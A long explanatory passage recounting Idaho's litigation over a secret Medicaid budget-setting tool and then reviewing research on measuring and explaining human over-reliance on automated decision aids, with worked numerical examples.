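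The paid claims, like the school districts' accounts, leave out needs that nobody met. If the department fitted the tool to past claims, as its use of them suggests, the new budgets would have repeated old shortages. The ruling doesn't discuss this problem.

The department knew it needed to recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. It had never counted how many participants received too little, nor checked whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily. Programme manager Jean Christensen said staff did look into complaints but conceded that they did not have a very good process for doing so.

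There was no count of inadequate budgets, only estimates from two department officials. Christensen thought that about 15% of participants had a computed budget that might need raising. Snow put the share of inadequate budgets at up to 10%. With about 3,600 participants at the time, those percentages correspond to 360 to 540 people, though the true share could be higher or lower. Winmill wrote that the tool "will produce" an inadequate budget for 10% to 15% of participants, which is firmer than either official's wording.

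Winmill objected that errors were certain to occur, yet the department neither tested for them nor gave participants a workable way to correct them. He said that he was not requiring perfection. An error rate of 10% or 15% would not by itself make a formula unacceptable, because officials who set 3,600 budgets by hand might well do worse.

### Who could change the figure

After receiving the notice, a participant had to draw up a plan of services that cost no more than the budget. State rules required him to acknowledge that the budget was a fixed amount. A care manager employed by the department then checked whether the plan met his needs and stayed within the limit. If it did not, she could reject all or part of it or work with him on a different plan. On appeal, a hearing officer could uphold her decision or send it back to her, but could not change the budget or approve a service she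 had refused.

A man with frequent seizures might have a budget that didn't cover anyone to watch him at night. His care manager and the hearing officer might both see the danger, but neither could approve a plan above the limit. If they kept to the limit, they were obeying a rule, whatever they thought of the number.

The department once offered a reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the tool's figure. Christensen reported that 62% of budgets rose afterwards. The department later abolished this step, but Winmill's ruling does not give the date or the reason.

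The 62% probably describes only the budgets that participants contested, and it isn't the tool's error rate. In the same declaration, Christensen estimated that about 15% of all budgets might need raising, so she can hardly have meant that reviewers raised 62% of all budgets. The two figures would be consistent if about a quarter of participants asked for a reconsideration, since 62% of a quarter is roughly 15%. People ask for one when they think their budget is too small, so the contested budgets weren't typical. A raise also doesn't prove that the original budget was wrong, because a sympathetic reviewer may have added money to an adequate one.

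Even so, the 62% is good evidence that this review was worth having, because the department itself judged the tool's figure too low in more than half of the cases it reconsidered.

Participants could still ask for an "informal review" by Christensen or one other programme manager. The two managers could raise a budget only to protect the person's "health and safety", a test that the legislature had put into state law in 2011. Neither the legislature nor the department defined the term, so Christensen used her own definition. When requests failed, the department told participants that they had lost but not why. Another route, called exception review, was closed to about a third of participants.

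The department also kept the scored booklet out of hearings, because its publisher feared losses from copying and wanted to keep the questions confidential. A participant who thought the assessor had overrated his ability to dress himself could look at the relevant answers but could not copy them or show them to the hearing officer. Winmill concluded that participants therefore could not prove an error in the booklet.

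Most participants would have needed someone to bring the appeal for them. Christensen said that the department didn't expect people with developmental disabilities to read the notices on their own, since they had guardians and planning teams. But almost 39% had no guardian, and 859 people, about a fifth of the programme, had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. Most clients of Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, couldn't read the notice. She explained that an appeal took hours of collecting documents and preparing witnesses, followed by a hearing that usually lasted two to four hours.

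Until 2009, the department's rules allowed it to pay coordinators for speaking up about a participant's unmet needs. The department then deleted that provision, so coordinators who helped with appeals mostly did so unpaid. A lawyer asked Christensen how the department made sure appeals were filed for people who had no family or volunteer to help them. She answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." A low number of appeals would therefore not have been evidence that the budgets were right.

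### The state's defence

The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than his budget allowed. Winmill replied that hundreds of budgets could still be inadequate even if the average looked sufficient. A simpler objection is that participants could not spend more than the limit, even if they needed more.

If two people each have a limit of $30,000, and one needs $20,000 of support while the other needs $40,000, the first spends $20,000 and the second spends $30,000. Their average spending is $25,000, which is under the limit even though the second person is $10,000 short. Average spending will be below the average limit under almost any tool, good or bad, as long as a few people have money left over. The state's figure suggests that budgets weren't too low for everyone, but even that is uncertain, because some participants may have left money unspent when they couldn't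 find staff.

Christensen said that the department had always meant to test the tool regularly but had received legal advice to halt testing and improvements during the lawsuit. This is believable because the suit came about six months after the July 2011 changes, before the first yearly recalculation would have been due. The halt delayed work that might have reduced the errors at issue in the suit. The legal advice doesn't explain why the department started using the tool without finding out why the software had rejected a quarter of the records.

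Each side had a statistical expert, and the two disagreed about how to correct the tool. Eppink told Stanley that the plaintiffs' experts had found fundamental statistical flaws in the formula's structure. Winmill ruled that he could not resolve the experts' dispute without a hearing, and urged the parties to agree on a better tool. They settled, so no court decided who was right about the statistics. Winmill based his finding that the tool was unreliable on the poor data, the lack of testing and the department's own estimates of how often it failed.

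### Trust, money and rules

Eppink thinks the department trusted the tool because a computer produced the numbers. "I don't actually get the sense they even knew how bad this was," he told Stanley. When he questioned officials under oath, each said that one of the others understood how the assessments turned into dollar amounts. If he remembers this correctly, this was a common kind of over-trust, in which people rely on a calculation because they assume a colleague has checked it.

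But Eppink was the opposing lawyer, and Winmill made no such finding. The officials' testimony only partly fits Eppink's account. Snow knew how many records had dropped out and that the Caldwell region was underrepresented. Christensen knew that reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, and she thought that 15% of participants might need more. So the department had contrary information, at least by the time they testified. Calling its continued use of the tool automation bias would require knowing whether the people who decided to keep it had seen these figures, and how they interpreted them.

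The wish to save money explains part of this. The cuts would have saved the state about $30 million a year, the amount the injunction restored. In 2011 the legislature also limited increases to cases of health and safety. An agency that has to spend less has little reason to look for budgets that are too low. But the state could have saved the same amount with an accurate tool by lowering every budget in proportion, so a wish to cut costs explains low budgets better than it explains arbitrary ones. Winmill did not find that the department had designed the tool to save money, and he accepted that Idaho may limit what it spends on the programme.

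The price of testing was probably a smaller obstacle. Eppink estimated that examining the tool would cost about $50,000 and doubted that a state Medicaid programme would choose to pay it. That is a small sum compared with $30 million a year, and about an eighth of the $400,234 in legal fees that Winmill ordered the state to pay in 2016. But the department paid nothing for an inadequate budget until somebody sued, while a test would have cost it money immediately and might have obliged it to spend more.

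The rules account for most of what happened to individual participants. Care managers and hearing officers could not raise the limit, so their compliance is not evidence of automation bias. The two managers who carried out informal reviews had some discretion, and the evidence slightly suggests that they did not show automation bias. Christensen said that she spent a long time on each appeal and looked for documents about the particular person. She expected participants to prove with medical or similar reports that they needed more, which meant presuming that the computed figure was adequate. But the health-and-safety test would have encouraged this even if she had not trusted the tool.

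Stanley presents the case as a warning about artificial intelligence. The ACLU of Idaho says a US Senate committee featured it in a 2023 hearing on AI in government. The tool was a spreadsheet that added and subtracted. Participants couldn't follow it because the state kept it secret, which would have made even a much simpler calculation just as obscure.

### The 2016 ruling and the settlement

On 28 March 2016 Winmill ruled that the budget tool was unconstitutional. Medicaid benefits count as property, and the constitutional guarantee of due process forbids a state from taking them away arbitrarily or without a fair procedure. He held that the cuts were arbitrary because the tool was unreliable, and that the appeals process was too weak to correct them.

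The judge gave the department 90 days to file plans for doing four things: letting participants see the scored booklet and use it on appeal, finding a committed helper for each person who appealed, defining "health and safety", and improving the tool and testing it regularly. He also gave preliminary approval to an agreement that would give participants and the public access to the department's budget formulas and data.

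The parties then negotiated a broader deal, the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016), filed with the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. The department admitted no liability but agreed to replace the tool with help from a consulting firm, the Human Services Research Institute, and to test the new model regularly under a court-approved plan. Winmill approved the settlement in January 2017. The parties aimed to finish within 24 months of a first meeting, and after 36 months the plaintiffs could ask him to set a deadline.

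In the meantime, participants keep the highest budget they have had since 1 July 2011, unless the old tool gives them more. The department went on running the tool every year, but it could now only raise the budgets of people already in the programme. New participants have no earlier budget to keep, so their first one appears to depend on the tool alone, unless they appeal.

The department missed both the 24-month goal and the 36-month mark. In the *Memorandum Decision & Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2020), Winmill allowed more time for restructuring services than for creating the new tool. In December 2020, he gave the department until June 2022.

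### A new tool and its secret manual

To replace the old booklet, the department chose the Supports Intensity Scale–Adult Version, an assessment owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. According to the ACLU of Idaho, 20 other states and the District of Columbia used the scale in September 2023. An assessor and the participant go through 49 items, such as interacting with people in the community. For each item, they try to agree on what kind of support the participant needs, how often and for how long, and rate each answer from 0 to 4.

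The department also planned to drop the old statistical formula. It would use the ratings to place each person at a support level, then look up in a table how many hours of each service people at that level typically use, given where they live and how they receive support. The budget would be

B = h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + … + hₙrₙ

where h is the number of hours of a service and r is the hourly rate Medicaid pays for it. This is easier to challenge than a constant with unexplained deductions. A participant can see that the table gives her ten hours of a service and argue that she needs fifteen. The table could still be wrong for her, but at least she would know which number to dispute.

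The difficulty was the manual that tells assessors how to choose the ratings. From late 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for participants to have access to it, and the publisher refused. The lawyers wanted participants who faced a cut to be able to get the manual on request, after signing a copyright notice. The department argued that its new budget notice, which listed every rating and the scoring key, was enough. It had also warned that the publisher might end the contract, which the publisher did in 2023.

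Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled for the participants in August 2023, in a *Memorandum Decision and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. She called the assessment a "black box" without the manual, because participants could see what went in and came out but not what happened in between. For an item such as interacting with community members, only the manual lists the factors the assessor should consider. Without it, a participant can't show that the assessor skipped one of them. Dale noted that the publisher sold the manual on its website, which did not explicitly bar anyone from buying it.

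The department offered a second assessment by a different assessor, but Dale doubted this would do more than postpone the problem. A second assessor might well rate the participant more accurately, but if both assessors misread the manual in the same way, the participant would still have no way to find out. The court let the ruling stand in March 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The publisher would no longer work with Idaho, so the department had to start looking for a tool again.

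### Contempt, and no new tool by 2026

In November 2024 Winmill appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out a settlement and reports to the judge. He and the parties chose Ruby Moore, who runs a disability advocacy office in Georgia. In March 2025 Winmill found the department in contempt of court for missing the 2022 deadline (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025).

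The department said it had been almost ready to comply when events made compliance impossible. Idaho had accepted extra federal Medicaid money during the pandemic, on condition that it did not cut back home and community services. Federal officials told the department it would have to run the old and new assessments side by side while this condition applied. The department decided that two assessments would burden participants and postponed the new tool until after March 2024. Winmill saw some merit in its reasons, but the department hadn't looked for money to run both systems, and it had postponed the tool on its own instead of asking him for more time.

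He did not blame the department for choosing an assessment with a secret manual. The plaintiffs called the choice a gamble, but their own lawyers had sat on the working group that compared the candidate assessments. Apparently nobody on either side had thought to ask about the manual, even though the case had begun with a secret formula.

Winmill called the contempt question close because the department had made serious efforts to comply. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one more year of monitoring. The plaintiffs had also wanted an interim system until the new tool was ready, in which budgets would follow each person's approved plan of services and only those who asked would get a computed figure. He refused because he thought building it would delay the permanent system. The refusal may have brought the permanent system sooner, but it left the tool he had found unconstitutional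 in use for longer.

The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), a briefing that lawmakers received in March, says the department was "back to square one" by January 2026 because a court had ordered it to find a completely different model. In Winmill's account, the court ruled only that participants must be able to see the manual, and the department had to start again because the publisher would not accept that.

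The delay has since given lawmakers a reason to cut spending. In 2022 they had raised the pay rates of firms that help disabled people live in their own homes, partly to fund services planned around the new tool. In 2026 they passed House Bill 863, which takes back $21.8 million of that money from 1 July. Some argued for the cut on the grounds that the tool had never arrived. Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that this cut and an earlier one together lower the firms' rates by 10%. The bill's supporters say that rates will still be 33% higher than four years ago. Jodi New, who owns one of the firms, had used the 2022 money to raise her staff's pay from $12 to $18 an hour, and she told lawmakers that the cuts would force some providers to close. Participants whose budgets are protected may then struggle to find anyone to hire.

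In mid-2026, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare was still promising participants, on its web page *About the KW Lawsuit*, that they would get their highest budget since July 2011 until a new model was ready. The page also still listed the abandoned assessment as the one Medicaid would use.

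## How over-reliance is measured

The Idaho records show what officials did once they had a computed figure, but not what they would have decided without it. Researchers who study over-reliance avoid this problem by asking people to make each decision twice, before and after they see the recommendation.

### Deciding twice

Psychologists call this the judge-advisor design. The person making the decision is the judge, and the decision aid is the advisor. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used it with 200 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the software's classification and could change their answer. Half also saw which words had influenced the classification. Each participant judged 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for every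 correct decision.

The researchers know the true answer in every case, so they can mark the first answer, the recommendation and the final answer as right or wrong. That gives eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues use only the four below, in which either the first answer or the recommendation is right, but not both, and the person sides with one of them. If the person and the software both say "fake" and she stays with "fake", nobody can tell whether she relied on the software or on herself.

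| First answer | Recommendation | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the aid |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Under-reliance |

The two error rates follow from the table:

over-reliance rate = right first answers abandoned for wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

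under-reliance rate = wrong first answers kept despite right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Schemmer and colleagues report relative self-reliance, which is 1 minus the over-reliance rate, and relative AI reliance, which is 1 minus the under-reliance rate.

Two cruder measures ignore who was right:

agreement rate = final answers that match the recommendation / all final answers

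switch rate = switches to the recommendation / all cases in which the first answer differed from it

For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |recommendation − first answer|

A caseworker who thinks a client needs 20 hours of help a week, sees a recommendation of 30 and settles on 25 has moved halfway to the recommendation, so her weight of advice is 0.5. She would score 0 if she ignored the recommendation and 1 if she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the recommendation equals the first answer, so *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, dropped such cases before calculating an average of 0.51. That average could mean that everyone moved about halfway, or that about half the answers followed the advice completely and the rest ignored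 it. It also doesn't show whether people were right to move. If the client does need 20 hours, any move towards 30 is a mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurance claims examiner judges whether each of 100 claims is genuine, and then sees a tool's verdict. She and the tool are both right on 62 claims. Only the tool is right on 23, only the examiner is right on 8, and neither is right on 7. So before seeing the tool's verdicts she is right on 70 claims, while the tool is right on 85.

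She keeps her answer whenever the tool agrees with her. When it disagrees, she switches in 18 of the 23 cases where it is right and in 5 of the 8 where it is wrong.

| Before the advice | Claims | Her right first answers | Switches | Her right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Only the tool right | 23 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the examiner right | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
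| Neither right | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 23 | 83 |

Her over-reliance rate is 5/8, or 62.5%, and her under-reliance rate is 5/23, or 21.7%. She still gained 18 right answers by using the tool and lost only 5, because the tool was right in most of their disagreements.

She also made both kinds of error, so calling her simply too trusting or too sceptical would be misleading. If her manager told her to trust the tool less, she might avoid some of the 5 bad switches but would probably lose some of the 18 good ones.

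| What the examiner does when the tool disagrees | Right final answers | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Switches as in the example | 83 | 62.5% | 21.7% |
| Always switches | 85 | 100% | 0% |
| Switches only when the tool is right | 93 | 0% | 0% |

An examiner who always switches to the tool's answer has the worst possible over-reliance rate, yet she still gets more claims right than the examiner in the example. Reducing over-reliance therefore isn't a sensible goal by itself. The examiner in the example could get at most 93 claims right, since neither she nor the tool had the right answer to the other 7.

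The examiner was not very good at telling right advice from wrong. She switched in 23 of the 31 disagreements. If she had picked those 23 at random, she would have averaged about 81 right answers, only two fewer than she got. Most of her improvement came from following a tool that was more accurate than she was. Her over-reliance rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 8 claims. One more bad switch would have raised it from 62.5% to 75%.

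### Mistakes that were reasonable at the time

A high over-reliance rate does not prove automation bias, because the rate is calculated in hindsight. When the examiner and her tool disagreed, the tool was right in 23 of 31 cases (74%). If nothing in the claim files suggested which answer was right, her best policy was to switch to the tool's answer every time, and her over-reliance rate would have been 100%.

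Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. The examiner's results are an example. Her final score is below the tool's 85, which suggests that she followed it too little, but 12 of her 17 final errors came from agreeing with a wrong verdict, a sign that she followed it too much.

They propose measuring the share of disagreements in which the person follows the tool, here 23 of 31, or 74%, and comparing it with what a perfectly rational person with the same information would do. If the files always showed who was right, the rational person would also have switched to the tool's answer in 23 disagreements. The examiner would then have followed the tool the right number of times but in the wrong cases, and she would need help recognising its mistakes. If the files showed nothing about who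 was right, the rational person would have switched all 31 times, and the examiner might only need to know how accurate the tool is.

This is a better diagnosis than an error rate alone, but it is harder to make because somebody has to work out what a rational person could have inferred from each file. That is difficult in an experiment, and more difficult in an office where nobody recorded the first answers.

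### What researchers use and where they disagree

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025. Many used several measures.

| Measure | Experiments using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
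| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy where the first answer and the advice differed | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so those measures are probably more common in the field than the table suggests. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers ask only whether people do better with the aid than without it, which doesn't measure reliance. The examiner is a success by that standard, but the comparison doesn't show her 5 bad switches.

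Researchers disagree mainly about cases like the 7 claims that the examiner and the tool both got wrong. Ten of the 22 experiments took what the review calls the traditional view, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude these cases because the advice didn't change the answer. The other two used a 2023 approach from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which keeps all eight sequences and counts a shared error as harmful reliance. This approach also uses odds ratios instead of proportions, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

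Schemmer and colleagues have a good reason to exclude shared errors, since a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of the software's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed the disease anyway. But the exclusion also hides a possible harm. An examiner who was unsure about a claim might have looked at it again if the tool hadn't given the same wrong answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) went further and withheld any advice that matched a participant's first answer, because none of the ten students in a trial run had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. This saves time but makes any harm from false reassurance impossible to observe.

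Even researchers who count the same errors may divide them by different totals. The formulas in Raees and Papangelis's own appendix divide both kinds of error by all first disagreements. The examiner's results then look like this:

| Definition | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 5 of 23 (21.7%) |
| Traditional: all wrong advice accepted, all right advice rejected | 12 of 15 (80%) | 5 of 85 (5.9%) |
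| Raees and Papangelis's appendix | 5 of 31 (16.1%) | 5 of 31 (16.1%) |

The last row makes her two weaknesses look equal, although she was far more likely to go wrong when the tool was wrong. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates from two experiments should check what the researchers divided by. (The same appendix prints the weight of advice upside down, which would give the caseworker a 2 instead of 0.5.)

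Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, instead compare the agreement rate with the tool's accuracy. The examiner agreed with the tool on 92 claims and it was right on 85, so by this test she over-relied. Under Guo and colleagues' method, she under-relied if the files contained no useful clues. The results don't conflict, because the two methods define reliance differently, but a headline that reported only one would mislead.

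### When the advice comes first

In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants gave an answer before they saw the advice. Many real decisions don't include this first step. A judge may find the risk score at the top of the file, and nobody records what she would have thought without it.

Asking people for a first answer can change how much they rely on the aid. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs with an AI tool. Those who had to commit to a diagnosis first agreed less with the tool, whether it was right or wrong, than those who saw its findings from the start. *First Impressions* (2026) similarly reports that AI summaries of customer reviews influence people most when they come before the reviews. The usual experiment asks for a first answer, so it probably understates how much people rely on advice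 they see immediately. Designers also use this step to reduce over-reliance.

If people see the advice before giving an answer of their own, researchers can still compare them with a similar group who don't have the aid. Suppose people working alone get 60% of a set of cases right, and people who see wrong advice on the same cases get 40% right. The advice misled people in at least a fifth of the cases, but the comparison can't identify which ones.

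### Errors of omission

The standard experiment is poorly suited to studying errors of omission because participants must examine every case and then receive a recommendation on each one. At work, a claims examiner may open only the claims that the tool flags. If the tool misses a false claim, she never examines it and so has no first answer to abandon.

To estimate how much people overlook because of an aid, a researcher needs problems that the aid fails to flag and a comparison group that looks for the same problems without it. If the unaided group finds 70% of the problems and the aided group finds 50%, the estimate is 20 percentage points.

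Researchers can plant errors to get enough cases. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 51% of planted false positives but only 40% of planted false negatives. The study probably understates how often people overlook false negatives at work, since the experts could see the AI's rating and knew that their task was to check it.

Checking only flagged cases also limits how much a better aid can help. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the American food-assistance programme. With an AI that flags every error it is able to detect, 21 jurisdictions meet the target for payment errors if reviewers check only flagged cases, and 27 meet it if ordinary reviews continue as well. The AI cannot detect some kinds of error, however well it performs on the others.

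### Tools that err too often

An accurate tool makes few mistakes, so an experiment needs many cases to measure how people respond to those mistakes. The hotel-review software was 86% accurate. In 16 ordinary reviews it would have made about two mistakes, and some participants would already have got those wrong. Schemmer and colleagues therefore chose the reviews so that the software was wrong on 8 of the 16. The researchers didn't tell participants that, on these reviews, the software was no more accurate than a coin toss.

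This makes the effect on accuracy a poor guide to real use. Suppose the claims examiner keeps the same switching habits but gets a tool that is right only half the time, with errors unrelated to hers. The tool alone would be right on 15 claims, and she alone would be right on 35. She would make about 12 good switches and 22 bad ones, so her right answers would fall from 70 to about 60, even though her over-reliance and under-reliance rates would be the same as before.

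In reality, her habits would probably change too. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI and under-relied on less skilled AI. If that holds in workplaces, experiments with error-prone tools understate how readily people accept a rare mistake from an accurate tool. The participants also usually differ from the people who make such decisions in practice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

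### Stated trust and change over time

Many researchers also ask people how much they trust an aid, which is much easier than measuring reliance. But trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always predict what a person does. A clerk may distrust a tool but follow it because she has 50 files left, or trust it in general but overrule it on a claim she knows well.

What people say about their trust in a tool or reliance on it is related to how often they follow its advice, but not closely enough for one measure to replace the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on an AI did follow it more often, but the correlation was .425, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw explanations followed correct advice 39%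 of the time, compared with 30% for those who did not, yet both groups gave the software almost the same trust score, about 4.4 out of 7.

A single session also can't show what happens after months of use. An examiner who gets 70 of 100 claims right on her own might get only 60 right without the tool a year later, because she has had less practice judging claims herself. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off and dividing the change in their performance by the time between tests. They have so far tried this measure only on simulated workers.

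## Why people accept wrong recommendations

An over-reliance rate measures how often people accept wrong advice, but not why. One claims examiner may skip the file because the tool is usually right. Another may read it without knowing the rule the tool broke, and a third may see the mistake but not want to fill in the form for overruling the tool. All three could have the same rate. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" encourages misunderstanding, because organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause.

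### Attention

Checking takes time, and it saves less time as an aid improves. Suppose a clerk needs two minutes to check a computed payment, and a wrong payment takes an hour to correct. If the aid is wrong 6% of the time, a check saves 3.6 minutes on average, which is more than the two minutes it takes. If the aid is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves only 0.6 minutes, and the clerk is better off not checking. But this counts only her own time. If a mistake leaves the recipient unable to pay his rent, the check may well have been worth two minutes, though the clerk has less reason to make it.

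In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a model in which complacency and automation bias are both largely problems of attention. A person with several tasks moves her attention away from the one the aid is handling. Because the aid is usually right, she learns that checking is unnecessary and checks even less. A failure can break this cycle, but only if she notices it. How quickly the cycle develops depends on the person, the system's reliability and how much else she has to do.

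Skitka and Mosier, with Mark Burdick of NASA, tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful or whether they would have missed the same problems without it. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) covered it as a warning about modern cockpits. Eighty students completed eight short simulated flight trials on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

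Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

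But the aid still improved the students' overall performance:

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the difference between the other two. The students gained about eleven correct responses from the aid and lost about six because of it. Such an aid may still be wrong for a cockpit, since one missed warning in flight may matter more than eleven slow responses to routine events.

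On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they also underestimated how often its instructions were right. This doesn't fit the usual explanation, that people follow computers because they overestimate the computers' accuracy. An explanation based on attention fits better, because a student who is busy with a joystick can doubt the aid and still not look at the gauge.

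### Failing to look or failing to believe

A student who followed a wrong instruction might never have looked at the gauge, or might have looked and trusted the computer more. Skitka ran three further studies, with 200 students in all, to find out which was more likely. In one, students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying an aircraft. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off 18 times, as the stated reliability of the two sources and the distance to an airport varied.

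Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if they followed the gauges. The average was 0.01. Similar studies about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor averaged −0.01 and 0.04. Students showed no overall preference for the computer and generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that errors of commission happen mainly because people don't check the other information, rather than seeing it and dismissing it.

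This is reasonable evidence, but the students were comparing percentages on paper, with both readings in front of them and nothing else to do. A person might weigh the two sources sensibly there and still believe a flashing alarm in a cockpit. In the aircraft study, one cluster of students also leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges, a split that the average doesn't show. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick themselves, in an experiment published in 2000, attributed errors of commission partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement.

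The reactor study suggests another cause, a readiness to act. When one source indicated a shutdown and the other showed no problem, students favoured the one indicating a shutdown. They leaned towards the computer by 0.36 when it recommended the shutdown, and towards the gauges by 0.38 when the gauges indicated it. In the flight simulation, the aid's wrong instructions always called for an action, so some of the students' errors may have come from a readiness to act rather than from trust in computers.

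### Effort

Disagreeing with a recommendation often takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work makes people let errors through. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand to control the errors.

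Each participant checked ten figures. The researchers scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong. Some participants, chosen at random, could reject a figure just by marking it as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one.

The participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues had predicted this from survey research, in which people stop giving certain answers once they learn that those answers lead to follow-up questions.

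The effect was small, however, and it didn't make people less accurate overall. Participants who had to enter corrections judged 68% of the figures correctly, against 66% for the others, and a regression that controlled for age, sex and other characteristics found no difference in accuracy. Those who had to enter corrections let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, which made up for the missed errors. The extra work seems to have discouraged people from rejecting figures when they weren't sure. That could still do harm where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, as it usually is when a doctor reads a scan for cancer.

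Offering a bonus made no meaningful difference. Half of the participants could earn £0.75 on top of their £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate 10%. Perhaps they thought they had little chance of winning the bonus, or were already doing their best.

Whether participants caught an error depended far more on the type of error than on the extra work or the bonus. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which emissions to count. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so some participants may not have read them, but others probably read them without understanding how they applied. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), which suggests the errors rarely made them stop and think.

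### Responsibility

A person may check less because she feels the aid has taken over part of her job. After the flight simulation, Skitka asked the students whether the aid had let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. The more they agreed, the more errors they had made, with correlations of .44 for omission and .66 for commission. But they answered afterward, so some may have been explaining or excusing what they had already done.

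In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with the co-pilot helping to watch for problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the students on their own. People often make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing, and that may have cancelled the benefit of a second person watching. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so they may have been too busy.

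If people check less because they feel less responsible, making them answer for their work should reduce their errors. It did in a 2000 flight simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, where students showed less automation bias if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people answer for probably matters a great deal. An official who has to justify how many cases she closes, for example, has a reason to check less.

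For professional pilots, by contrast, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots already answer for the lives of their passengers, so an experimenter's demand may have added little. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, although some of the pilots may have taken part in both studies. This is weaker evidence than a successful experiment would be, because a conscientious pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check her instruments, even if the feeling doesn't cause the checking.

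Accountability may also matter more when an aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable to try to identify enemies in a simulated combat task. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

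### Attitudes, first impressions and confidence

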